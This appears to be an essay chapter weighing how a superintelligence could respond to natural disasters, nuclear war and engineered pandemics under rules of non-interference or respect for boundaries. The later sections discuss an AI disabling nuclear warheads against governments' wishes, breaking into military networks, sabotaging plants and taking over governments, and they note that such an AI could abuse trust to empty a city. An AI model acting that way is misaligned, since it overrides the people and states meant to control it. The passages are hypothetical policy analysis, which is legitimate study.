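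Doubling the diameter makes an asteroid eight times heavier, so the method quickly becomes useless for large objects. People could send heavier spacecraft, or many of them, but for a kilometre-wide asteroid they would probably need nuclear explosives, which nobody has tried. The estimate for 60 metres is doubtful because an asteroid that small might break apart. If an asteroid of any size were discovered only a few months before impact, people would have no time to build a spacecraft and could only evacuate the area.

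The value of β is also hard to predict. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) describes a simulation which suggested that the European spacecraft Hera would find no crater on Dimorphos, because the crash had probably remodelled the whole body. Hera arrived in late 2026, and its images show a crater almost as wide as the asteroid. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that one side of Dimorphos is now flat, the asteroid is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the pair. Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no change. The mission's lead scientist, Patrick Michel, says in Greenwood (2026), *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, that the answer is "all three at once", since the far side looks untouched.

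DART pushed its target, Dimorphos, harder than the models had predicted. If models overestimated the push on an asteroid heading for Earth, it could stay on course. Hera is due to move closer and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will study the interior of Dimorphos. The results should help engineers predict how other loosely packed asteroids would respond, though perhaps not solid ones.

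A humanity left alone would probably cope with most asteroids, given a few more decades to find them and practise deflecting them. A superintelligence could do the job now. This might take it little extra effort, because an AI with machines across the solar system would need to track asteroids anyway to protect its own equipment.

### The tsunami of 26 December 2004

At 7:58 a.m. local time, a fault ruptured off the coast of northern Sumatra, causing a magnitude 9.1 earthquake. The sea floor rose and lifted the water above it, and waves spread across the Indian Ocean at about the speed of a jet airliner. The US Geological Survey puts the number of dead and missing at about 228,000.

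| Country | Time from earthquake to first waves | Dead and missing (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 15 to 30 minutes in Aceh | 167,000 |
| Thailand | Just under 2 hours | 8,000 |
| Sri Lanka | About 2 hours | 35,000 |
| India | About 2 hours on the mainland, less on the islands | 16,000 |
| Somalia | About 7 hours | 300 |

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed nearly 60,000 people outside Indonesia, most of them on coasts that the waves took about two hours to reach. Many of them could have reached safety on foot in 20 minutes.

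Scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes. They first estimated its magnitude at 8.0, which implies about one forty-fifth of the energy it actually released. They correctly told countries around the Pacific that they were in no danger. But they had no sensors in the Indian Ocean to detect the wave, so they learned from news reports that people were dying, and they had no system for alerting the countries around that ocean.

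These scientists lacked the information to issue a warning and the means to deliver it. A superintelligence would have both. Within a minute or two, it could work out the size of the earthquake and when the tsunami would reach each beach, but under strict non-interference it would not warn anyone.

Warnings could have saved many of the people killed by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In several places, people survived because they were warned or recognised the signs. On the island of Simeulue, close to where the fault broke, the waves arrived in about ten minutes. The islanders had passed down a story since a tsunami in 1907, and its lesson was to run for the hills if the sea drew back after an earthquake. Only seven of about 78,000 died. On a beach in Thailand, a ten-year-old British girl, Tilly Smith, recognised the signs from a recent geography lesson, and her parents and the hotel staff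 cleared the beach in time. Officials in Kenya had hours to react to the news from Asia and closed beaches; one person drowned there.

If a message had enabled half of the Indonesian victims and four-fifths of the others to reach high ground, about 130,000 people would have lived. Those fractions are guesses, and a warning would have done less for anyone who was ill, trapped in a collapsed building or out of reach of a radio. But a warning that saved only a quarter of the victims would still have prevented as many deaths as natural disasters cause in an average year.

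Countries around the Indian Ocean have since built a warning system with seismometers, tide gauges and deep-sea sensors. It would probably save most people on the distant coasts if the same thing happened again, but it works less well close to the source. In September 2018 an earthquake at Palu, in Indonesia, sent waves ashore within minutes, and more than 4,000 people died in the combined disaster. Three months later part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea and killed over 400 people on nearby coasts. No large earthquake came first, so nothing triggered an alarm.

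### Earthquakes on land

Collapsing buildings cause most earthquake deaths. In 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people. A few weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released some 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. The Haitian earthquake was deadlier partly because it struck close to a crowded capital. Chile also had strict building rules and enforced them.

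Japan and some other countries can warn people after an earthquake has begun. Sensors near the fault pick up the fast, weak waves that travel ahead of the destructive ones, and phones sound an alarm. People get a few seconds, or perhaps a minute if they are far from the fault, which is long enough to stop a train or get under a table.

No scientist has ever predicted the time, place and size of a major earthquake. It is unclear whether a superintelligence could, because when a fault slips may depend on tiny details of the rock many kilometres down, which no instrument on the surface can detect. If a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, it would only need to say which towns should sleep outdoors that week. If it couldn't, it might still list the buildings most likely to collapse, but somebody would have to pay to strengthen them. Engineers already know how to do that, but poor countries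 mostly lack the money, as they do for malaria treatment.

### An eruption like Tambora's

In April 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted with more force than any other in recorded history. Ash and hot gas killed around 10,000 people on the island of Sumbawa. Tens of thousands more starved or died of disease there and on neighbouring Lombok, because ash had buried the fields.

The eruption also threw tens of millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, far above the rain that would have washed it out. The gas formed a thin haze of droplets that reflected sunlight for two or three years and cooled the world by roughly half a degree Celsius on average. The cooling was much greater in some places and came in the growing season. New England had frosts in June, July and August 1816. Crops rotted in the rain across western Europe, where grain prices doubled in some regions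 and hungry people rioted. Famine struck Yunnan in south-western China.

Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, in *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (2022), put the chance of an eruption of this size or larger this century at one in six. The estimate comes from counting layers of volcanic sulphur in polar ice.

People can prepare for the eruption itself. Before Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, Filipino and American scientists measured the volcano's swelling, earthquakes and gas, and persuaded the authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people. The US Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives. Many other dangerous volcanoes have few instruments or none, and the next big eruption may come from one that has been quiet for centuries.

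Preparing for the lost harvests is harder. Farmers grow nearly three billion tonnes of cereals a year, and the world's stores hold a little under a third of that. If an eruption cut the harvest by 10 percent for two years, the shortfall would be about 600 million tonnes. The stores could cover it on paper, and farmers could also feed less grain to animals, which eat about a third of it. In practice, though, about half of the stored grain is in China, and governments tend to ban exports when prices rise, as several did with rice in 2008. Poor people in importing countries would go hungry while the world still had enough food. (A large nuclear war could dim the Sun far more than this.)

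No one knows how to stop an eruption. A superintelligence might find a way, perhaps by slowly drawing heat out of the magma, but it might have to start centuries ahead. It could more easily warn people which volcano would erupt and roughly when. Ten years' notice would give governments time to stockpile food and agree on how to share it, though they might not.

### Why nature is unlikely to wipe people out

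If an AI refused to help with natural disasters, people would die who could have been saved. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, addresses whether humanity as a whole would also be in danger. It starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, instead of adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, because such a list could omit a danger nobody has thought of.

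If the chance of extinction from natural causes is μ in every year, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μT)

With T = 200,000, some values of μ make humanity's survival very hard to explain.

| Yearly chance of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% |

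"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century. Counting the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000 a year. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far smaller. The 10 percent in the table is the chance that humanity would survive 200,000 years if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000. Calculating how likely the risk is to be that high would also require an estimate of the risk made beforehand.

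An obvious objection is survivorship bias, since nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Even if 999 out of 1,000 species like ours died out early, members of the remaining one would look back on a long, safe history and be wrong to feel reassured by it.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall model this effect and conclude that it is unlikely to change their bounds. The bias can be severe only if nobody could have asked the question until their species was very old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, half of all species facing it would die out within 7,000 years. If their members could think about extinction from early on, nearly all who did would belong to young species, and it would be very surprising to find oneself in one that was 200,000 years old. The objection is stronger if science could not have begun until a species had existed for about that long. This isn't absurd,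 since people took most of 200,000 years to invent writing, but it is hard to see why every species would need so much time.

They also compare their bounds with evidence that depends much less on human survival, since people would be here to study the fossils of other mammals however long those species had lasted. Mammal species typically last around a million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million, which is consistent with a low natural risk.

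The argument assumes that people today are about as hard to kill off as their ancestors were. Today's eight billion people live on every continent, with stores of food and some ability to deflect asteroids, but most depend on farms and power grids that their ancestors didn't need. A disaster that broke these systems could kill billions without coming close to causing extinction.

Under strict non-interference, natural disasters would take a steady toll and occasionally cause a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably survive. The bound on natural extinction risk rests on the 200,000 years that humans have lived with hazards such as volcanoes. It doesn't apply to dangers people have created, such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about 80 years.

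### Whom a rescue would disturb

Nobody owns an asteroid, and it has no boundary, in Critch's sense, that an AI could violate. An AI could nudge one off course twenty years before impact without touching any person, house or country. By Critch's measure, the impact itself would be a violation, since it would destroy people's skin and walls without their consent. A night-watchman AI might still let the asteroid hit because its job is narrow, even though deflecting it would infringe on no one.

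Pushing an asteroid off course moves its predicted point of impact across the globe until the asteroid misses the Earth altogether. If the push fell short, an asteroid heading for one country could hit another, whose people had been safe and had not agreed to the deflection. Human space agencies would have to take this risk seriously. A superintelligence that acted early could push hard enough to make a miss certain, or it could send astronomers the coordinates and leave the decision to governments.

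A warning, like a published cure, leaves people to decide what to do. Someone on a beach in Sri Lanka can hear it and choose to stay. An AI might violate the state's boundary if it seized every phone in the country to deliver the warning, but it could instead send the warning to the national weather service, as a foreign scientist would.

False alarms harm people. Evacuations cost money, and some patients die when hospitals move them. An AI that people had learned to trust could also abuse that trust, for example by emptying a city for its own purposes. These are reasons to check a warning when there is time. Astronomers could check an asteroid's position within a night or two. A tsunami leaves less time, but seismometers would confirm the earthquake within minutes, and tide gauges would soon show whether a wave was coming.

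Other kinds of help would need permission. Cooling the magma under Tambora would mean drilling in Indonesia, and the Indonesian government could refuse. Clearing volcanic haze from the stratosphere would alter every country's weather, and some countries might object. An AI that respected boundaries would have reason to hesitate before doing either, but not before warning people about a tsunami two hours from shore or deflecting an asteroid decades before it would hit a city.

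## Nuclear war

Nine countries held about 12,000 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. If they used a large share of these, the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and smoke from burning cities could dim the Sun and starve several billion more. Under strict non-interference, a superintelligence would do nothing to stop such a war, even if it began with a false alarm, such as someone mistaking sunlight for missiles.

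### Arsenals and arms control in late 2026

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which counts them every year. Armed forces could use about 9,745 of these, roughly 130 more than a year earlier according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Most of the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States have 83 percent of the usable warheads. China has about 620 and is adding to them faster than any other country.

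Until it expired on 5 February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but that the United States never formally replied. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

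For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity, though it calls this highly unlikely. Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but the submarines would take many months. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that within a week of the expiry, the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines.

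On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen, China, that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. It may have softened its position, since Xi did not repeat its usual demand that the others make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), director Daryl Kimball calls the outcome "woefully insufficient" and proposes that the three countries,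 Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the crew, who monitored satellites designed to detect the flames of American missiles. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. It reported one launch from the United States, then four more.

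The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they saw no missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the new system might be unreliable. He told the command centre above him that the alarm was false. The Sun Journal quotes him as saying he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He then had about 15 minutes to wait before any missiles would hit.

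Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the satellite had probably seen. It was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, looking at the United States across the edge of the Earth. When the alarm sounded, the Sun was directly behind the missile fields at Malmstrom, Montana, as seen from the satellite. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight towards it. Soviet engineers had chosen the shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight, but close to the equinox the angle had the opposite effect. The role of the clouds is a guess, although a Soviet inquiry also blamed the way the software handled difficult lighting.

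The physicist Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the false alarm Petrov handled was extremely unlikely to lead to nuclear war, although Petrov is often credited with preventing one. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, and other officers would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they hadn't, the most they could have obtained from the country's leaders was a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. They could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack.

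Forden, Podvig's former co-author, is more worried. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, he suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles. Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains the steps a launch required, though he admits that the records are fragmentary. It is less reassuring about the next false alarm, because Russia's published doctrine has since 2020 allowed it to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the statement may be partly meant to keep an attacker guessing.

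A superintelligence could have told Petrov within seconds that the alarm came from sunlight reflecting off clouds while the Sun was lined up with his satellite and the Montana missile fields, and that no missile had left its silo. It would not have needed access to Soviet computers, because the satellite's orbit, the position of the Sun and the weather over Montana were all visible from outside.

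Petrov might not have believed it. Forden makes a similar point about an American plan to share warning data with Russia, since no Russian commander would expect the United States to report its own attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people normally don't know how an AI reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is right. The explanation about the Sun would have helped, because Petrov's staff could have checked the geometry. But they could not have checked it against a satellite at a different angle, because the Soviet Union apparently didn't add one until the following year.

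Petrov would also have had good reason to listen to the AI if it had correctly explained earlier false alarms. In 1978 a Soviet radar commander ran a training exercise without telling his superiors, and an alarm about a Chinese attack reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it seven minutes before the supposed impact. In 1979 someone at the American warning centre loaded a training tape that showed a massive Soviet strike, and in 1980 a faulty chip there made screens show two incoming missiles, then none, then 200.

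### How likely a nuclear war is

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimates, published in 2024, were 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the forecasters.

If the risk is the same every year, the experts' estimate is equivalent to about 0.24 percent a year and the forecasters' to about 0.05 percent. The risk accumulates over longer periods in the same way as the risk of natural extinction.

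| Period | Chance at the experts' rate | Chance at the forecasters' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 5% | 1% |
| 100 years | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 38% |

The bottom row is not a prediction, since people might abolish nuclear weapons or develop worse ones long before then. But a superintelligence could keep the same policy for a thousand years, and a danger that looks small over two decades becomes large if it persists. The estimates predate the end of New START, and they rest on judgement because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war.

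### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire. If the fires were intense enough, they would carry soot above the clouds, where sunlight would warm it and lift it higher. Like the haze from Tambora, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

Xia, Robock and colleagues, in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (*Nature Food*, 2022), estimated how many people would starve as a result. They considered six wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to predict the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed these into one model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of ocean fish. They then calculated how many calories each country would have once its stored food ran out.

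The first five scenarios below are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States and its allies. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Killed in the attacks | Would starve by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
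| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, the calories from the four crops fall by about 7 percent over the first five years. In the largest, farmland cools by nearly 15 degrees Celsius, and the harvest falls by about 90 percent in the worst year. The estimates of starvation assume that international trade stops and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gives the rest none.

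The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the smallest of these wars and found that only about 0.2 million tonnes would get that high, far too little to cause a famine. Alan Robock, who co-wrote the Nature Food study, and several colleagues replied that the simulation had too little fuel to burn and had stopped after 40 minutes, before a firestorm could develop. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the result depends on how much fuel a city contains. Soot from a densely built city could cool the world for years, but soot from a sparser one would mostly stay low enough for rain to remove it.

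Some evidence supports each side. Smoke from the burning oil wells of Kuwait in 1991 stayed low, contrary to what some scientists had feared. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as the models predict.

The largest scenario also requires the countries involved to fire 4,400 warheads at cities. That is more than all nine nuclear states had deployed in January 2026, although they had enough in storage to make up the difference. In a real war they would aim many of their warheads at silos and airfields in thinly populated areas, where there is less to burn.

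The assumptions about food are also open to challenge. Xia and colleagues found that wasting less food would help only a little, but people might do more than that. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, 2025) reviews foods that need little sunlight or can grow in a cold climate, such as seaweed. Factories could also turn wood into sugar or grow edible bacteria on natural gas. These foods could save a great many people if governments had prepared and kept trading. But the 2022 estimates leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the harvests worse.

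Later research has not settled the matter. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University modelled maize alone and found that the largest war would cut the harvest by 80 percent. The loss rose to 87 percent when they included crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that would get through after hot soot destroyed part of the ozone layer. Planting faster-maturing varieties recovered some of the harvest in the model. That year a US National Academies committee reviewed the field and found large uncertainties at nearly every step, including how much of a modern city would burn. A large war would very probably cause a famine, but the death toll could be well below five billion.

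### Whether the harm would be self-inflicted

If a nuclear war broke out in a world that an AI had left alone, most of the victims would have had no part in building or firing the weapons. People might still call the war self-inflicted, which would be accurate in one respect, since humans would have built and fired every weapon.

In the India–Pakistan war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the attacks would kill 164 million people. The study uses the world population of 2010, when the two countries had about 1.4 billion people between them. Even if every survivor in both countries starved, about 1.2 billion people elsewhere would starve too, almost half of the total. Some Indians and Pakistanis would live, so people in other countries would probably make up more than half.

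In a war between the United States and Russia, a larger share of the victims would live outside the warring countries. The two had about 450 million people in 2010, so at least 4.9 billion of the 5.3 billion people who starved would live elsewhere. Even if Britain, France and China also fired weapons, and everyone in all five countries starved, 3.4 billion of the victims would live in countries that had not fired any.

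Some governments without nuclear weapons share the responsibility. Germany relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and Belarus has invited Russia to station weapons on its soil. Countries that banned food exports after the war would also cause some of the deaths. But a farmer in Ethiopia plays no part in any of this, and neither do most people in the countries that fight. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and in the Soviet Union the decision probably took three people.

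Harm is better described as "self-inflicted" when the person who takes the risk also suffers the harm, as when a smoker gets lung cancer. Nuclear war can seem self-inflicted only if humanity counts as a single person. Soot that drifts over a border and ruins crops violates the boundaries of the people there, because none of them agreed to it. A night-watchman AI would therefore have a clear reason to act, though some ways of acting would themselves violate boundaries.

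### Correcting a false alarm

The least intrusive rescue is a message like the one Petrov could have received, which an officer can ignore as someone on a beach can ignore a tsunami warning. The AI would cross a state's boundary if it broke into a military network to find a fault, as it might have wanted to do with the faulty American chip. But it could have watched the Soviet silos from space and reported that they were closed. Countries already watch one another's missile fields this way, and have long accepted it as a means of checking that others are keeping to treaties.

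Nuclear deterrence means that a country refrains from attacking because it expects nuclear retaliation. An AI that corrected false alarms would leave this threat in place while removing one cause of accidental war. But if the AI always corrected them, a government might take its silence as confirmation that an alarm was real. The government could then confidently fire its own missiles before the first warhead landed, whereas today it might hesitate. American officials and analysts have debated such a policy, known as launch on warning, for decades. As the National Security Archive (2019) recounts, the science adviser Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Ronald Reagan, condemned it.

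An AI that gave help on request could also offer to count warheads. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian and Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases in the near future. If all three governments trusted the AI, it could inspect the bases with their permission. Inspections would not help if the governments didn't want to limit their arsenals.

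### Intercepting missiles in flight

Shooting down a missile destroys a government's property, but the strike already under way would violate the boundaries of everyone in the target city. A long-range missile spends most of its flight in outer space, which no country owns, so an AI could intercept it there without entering the territory of the country that fired it. Intercepting it in its first few minutes would be more intrusive, and debris might fall on people below.

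The effect on deterrence depends on whom the shield protects. One Soviet document assumed that about 15 percent of the country's mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack and could destroy 80 targets in return. A shield over the United States that stopped nine in ten missiles would have reduced the number of targets destroyed to eight. An American president might then have been more tempted to strike first, and Soviet leaders would have had a strong reason to build more missiles. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists considers Golden Dome, the space-based shield the United States is planning, incompatible with the idea that both sides accept being vulnerable.

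A superintelligence could avoid the problem by protecting every country equally. That would remove the advantage of striking first, but also the threat of nuclear retaliation. Pakistan relies on that threat partly to deter India's larger army, so an invasion might become more likely. If the AI kept its shield secret, fear of one another's missiles would still deter governments until someone fired one and revealed the shield.

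### Disabling weapons in advance

An AI might instead make the warheads useless before anyone tried to launch them, for example by damaging their electronics. It would have to gain access to silos, submarines and military networks in peacetime, against the wishes of governments that might never have used the weapons. This would clearly violate the boundaries of the nine nuclear-armed states, though it need not injure anyone.

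It would also have to disable all the weapons at almost the same time. If Russia discovered that its warheads no longer worked and believed that American ones still did, its leaders would expect an attack or a demand for surrender. Like a shield, disabling every weapon would end nuclear deterrence and might make conventional wars more likely.

A milder version would leave the warheads intact but delay any launch by several hours. Governments could still retaliate if enough of their weapons and commanders survived, and they would have time to discover that an alarm was false. The Soviet Union accepted a similar delay when it planned to absorb the first explosions before retaliating. If governments agreed to the delay, the AI would not be violating their boundaries.

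### Taking control from governments

The most intrusive rescue is for the AI to take over the governments that have nuclear weapons. This would violate the boundaries of those states and take away their citizens' power to govern themselves, including the billions who have no say over nuclear weapons. Deterrence would no longer matter, because no independent governments would be left to deter. People would instead depend entirely on the AI's good behaviour.

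The attempt could itself start a war, because a government that saw an AI seizing its command network might fire its missiles while it still could. The Soviet Union built a backup system, Perimeter, that could send launch orders to the silos after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A careful AI would therefore disable the weapons first, which would remove the immediate danger of nuclear war.

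Taking control would then mainly prevent governments from building new weapons. An AI could do this more narrowly by monitoring the supply of enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these, and countries produce them in large plants that are hard to hide. The AI would still have to inspect those plants for as long as people knew how to make a bomb, and sabotage any plant that a government used for weapons.

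## Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a microbe that people have altered or built. It could start in one small laboratory, through a mistake or because one person wanted it to, whereas a government that wants nuclear weapons has to build large plants that other countries can see. Nobody has shown that an engineered pandemic has ever happened, so the best guide to the damage is covid-19, whose origin scientists still dispute.

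### Deaths from covid-19 and the vaccines

About 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than expected from earlier trends, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from covid-19. The other 15 million or so include people who died of the virus without being tested, and people who died of something else because hospitals could not treat them. In 2021, the worst year, 17.9 percent more people died than expected. The Global Burden of Disease study puts the four-year toll at 18 million.

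The first fully tested vaccine was ready in eleven months, compared with about four years for the previous record, a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later and gave its first volunteer a dose in March. In December, Britain became the first country to give a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, to people outside a trial. Deaths in 2020 were still 6.2 percent above the expected level, or roughly 3.5 million people, and nearly all of them died before they could have had a vaccine.

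Researchers disagree widely about how many deaths the vaccines prevented. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated 19.8 million in the first year of vaccination. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. The lower estimate is about the number of people natural disasters kill in 50 years.

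### Why an engineered pandemic could be worse

Covid-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, while smallpox killed about three in ten. Natural selection favours microbes that spread, whether or not they kill, but a person who built one might want it to spread and kill. An attacker could also watch how governments responded and try again.

An accident could be worse than a natural outbreak if the people responsible hid it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak did not spread further. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

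So far, the difficulty of making and using biological weapons has protected people from terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and money, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it infected nobody. Treaties have protected people less well. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 parties to the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

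AI may be making pandemics easier to engineer. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, or about one chance in four over a century. It rose to 1.5 percent a year, or nearly four in five over a century, if an AI could match a top team of virologists in a test of practical laboratory problems. One of OpenAI's models had already done so by the time the study appeared. The experts estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent a year. Like the nuclear estimates, these numbers are judgements, and they concern a much smaller disaster than a nuclear war.

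The weaker AI that people might use to find cures could also help someone start a pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard assessment, covers both biological AI tools and ways to detect, trace and recover from an attack. As the title suggests, an attacker has less to gain from harming a country that can recover quickly. But the prospect of a quick recovery would not deter someone who simply wanted to kill people, and it would not prevent accidents.

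### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things consistently use one form of each, building DNA from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse everything at once, so somebody would have to build it.

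In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., *Science*, 2024), they write that most of them had at first doubted that these bacteria could be a major danger. Some had hoped to create them.

Their main worry is the immune system, which recognises a microbe by the shapes of its molecules. Receptors that fit an ordinary bacterium would fit its mirror image badly, so the body's first response might be weak. Antibody production might fail too. Immune cells normally cut an invader's proteins into fragments and show them to other cells, which then help the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

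Bacteria constantly get through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body usually kills them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply until they killed their host. Since they would not need special adaptation to people, they might also infect many animals and plants. They would be safe from the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria, and perhaps from many of the microbes that eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using much of the food in nature because its molecules have the wrong handedness, but Adamala and colleagues think the bacteria could find enough nutrients without handedness to grow in many places.

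Nobody has tested these predictions on a living mirror bacterium, because none exists. The evidence comes from mirror molecules and what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) collected the views of several scientists. One was terrified that a release would mean "we're done", while another did not take the threat seriously because nobody had come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be stable or competitive outside a laboratory.

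His doubt is reasonable, but the warning could still be right. It is a weaker objection that success is far off, since the warning is about what to do before anyone succeeds. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that success is 10 to 30 years away. AI could shorten that. Once mirror bacteria were growing in soil and wild animals, people might never get rid of them.

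Laboratories could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature to contain them, but Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacteria might evolve a way around this, that accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and that other people could build a version without the safeguard. Most existing antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria, although WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few might and that scientists could probably develop vaccines. Doctors could give these drugs and vaccines to people, but no one could treat all the plants and animals in the wild and on farms.

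Adamala and colleagues asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe. They want funders to refuse to support such work, and they want rules to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They do not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules. Some of these molecules could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without mirror bacteria.

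### What governments and funders have agreed

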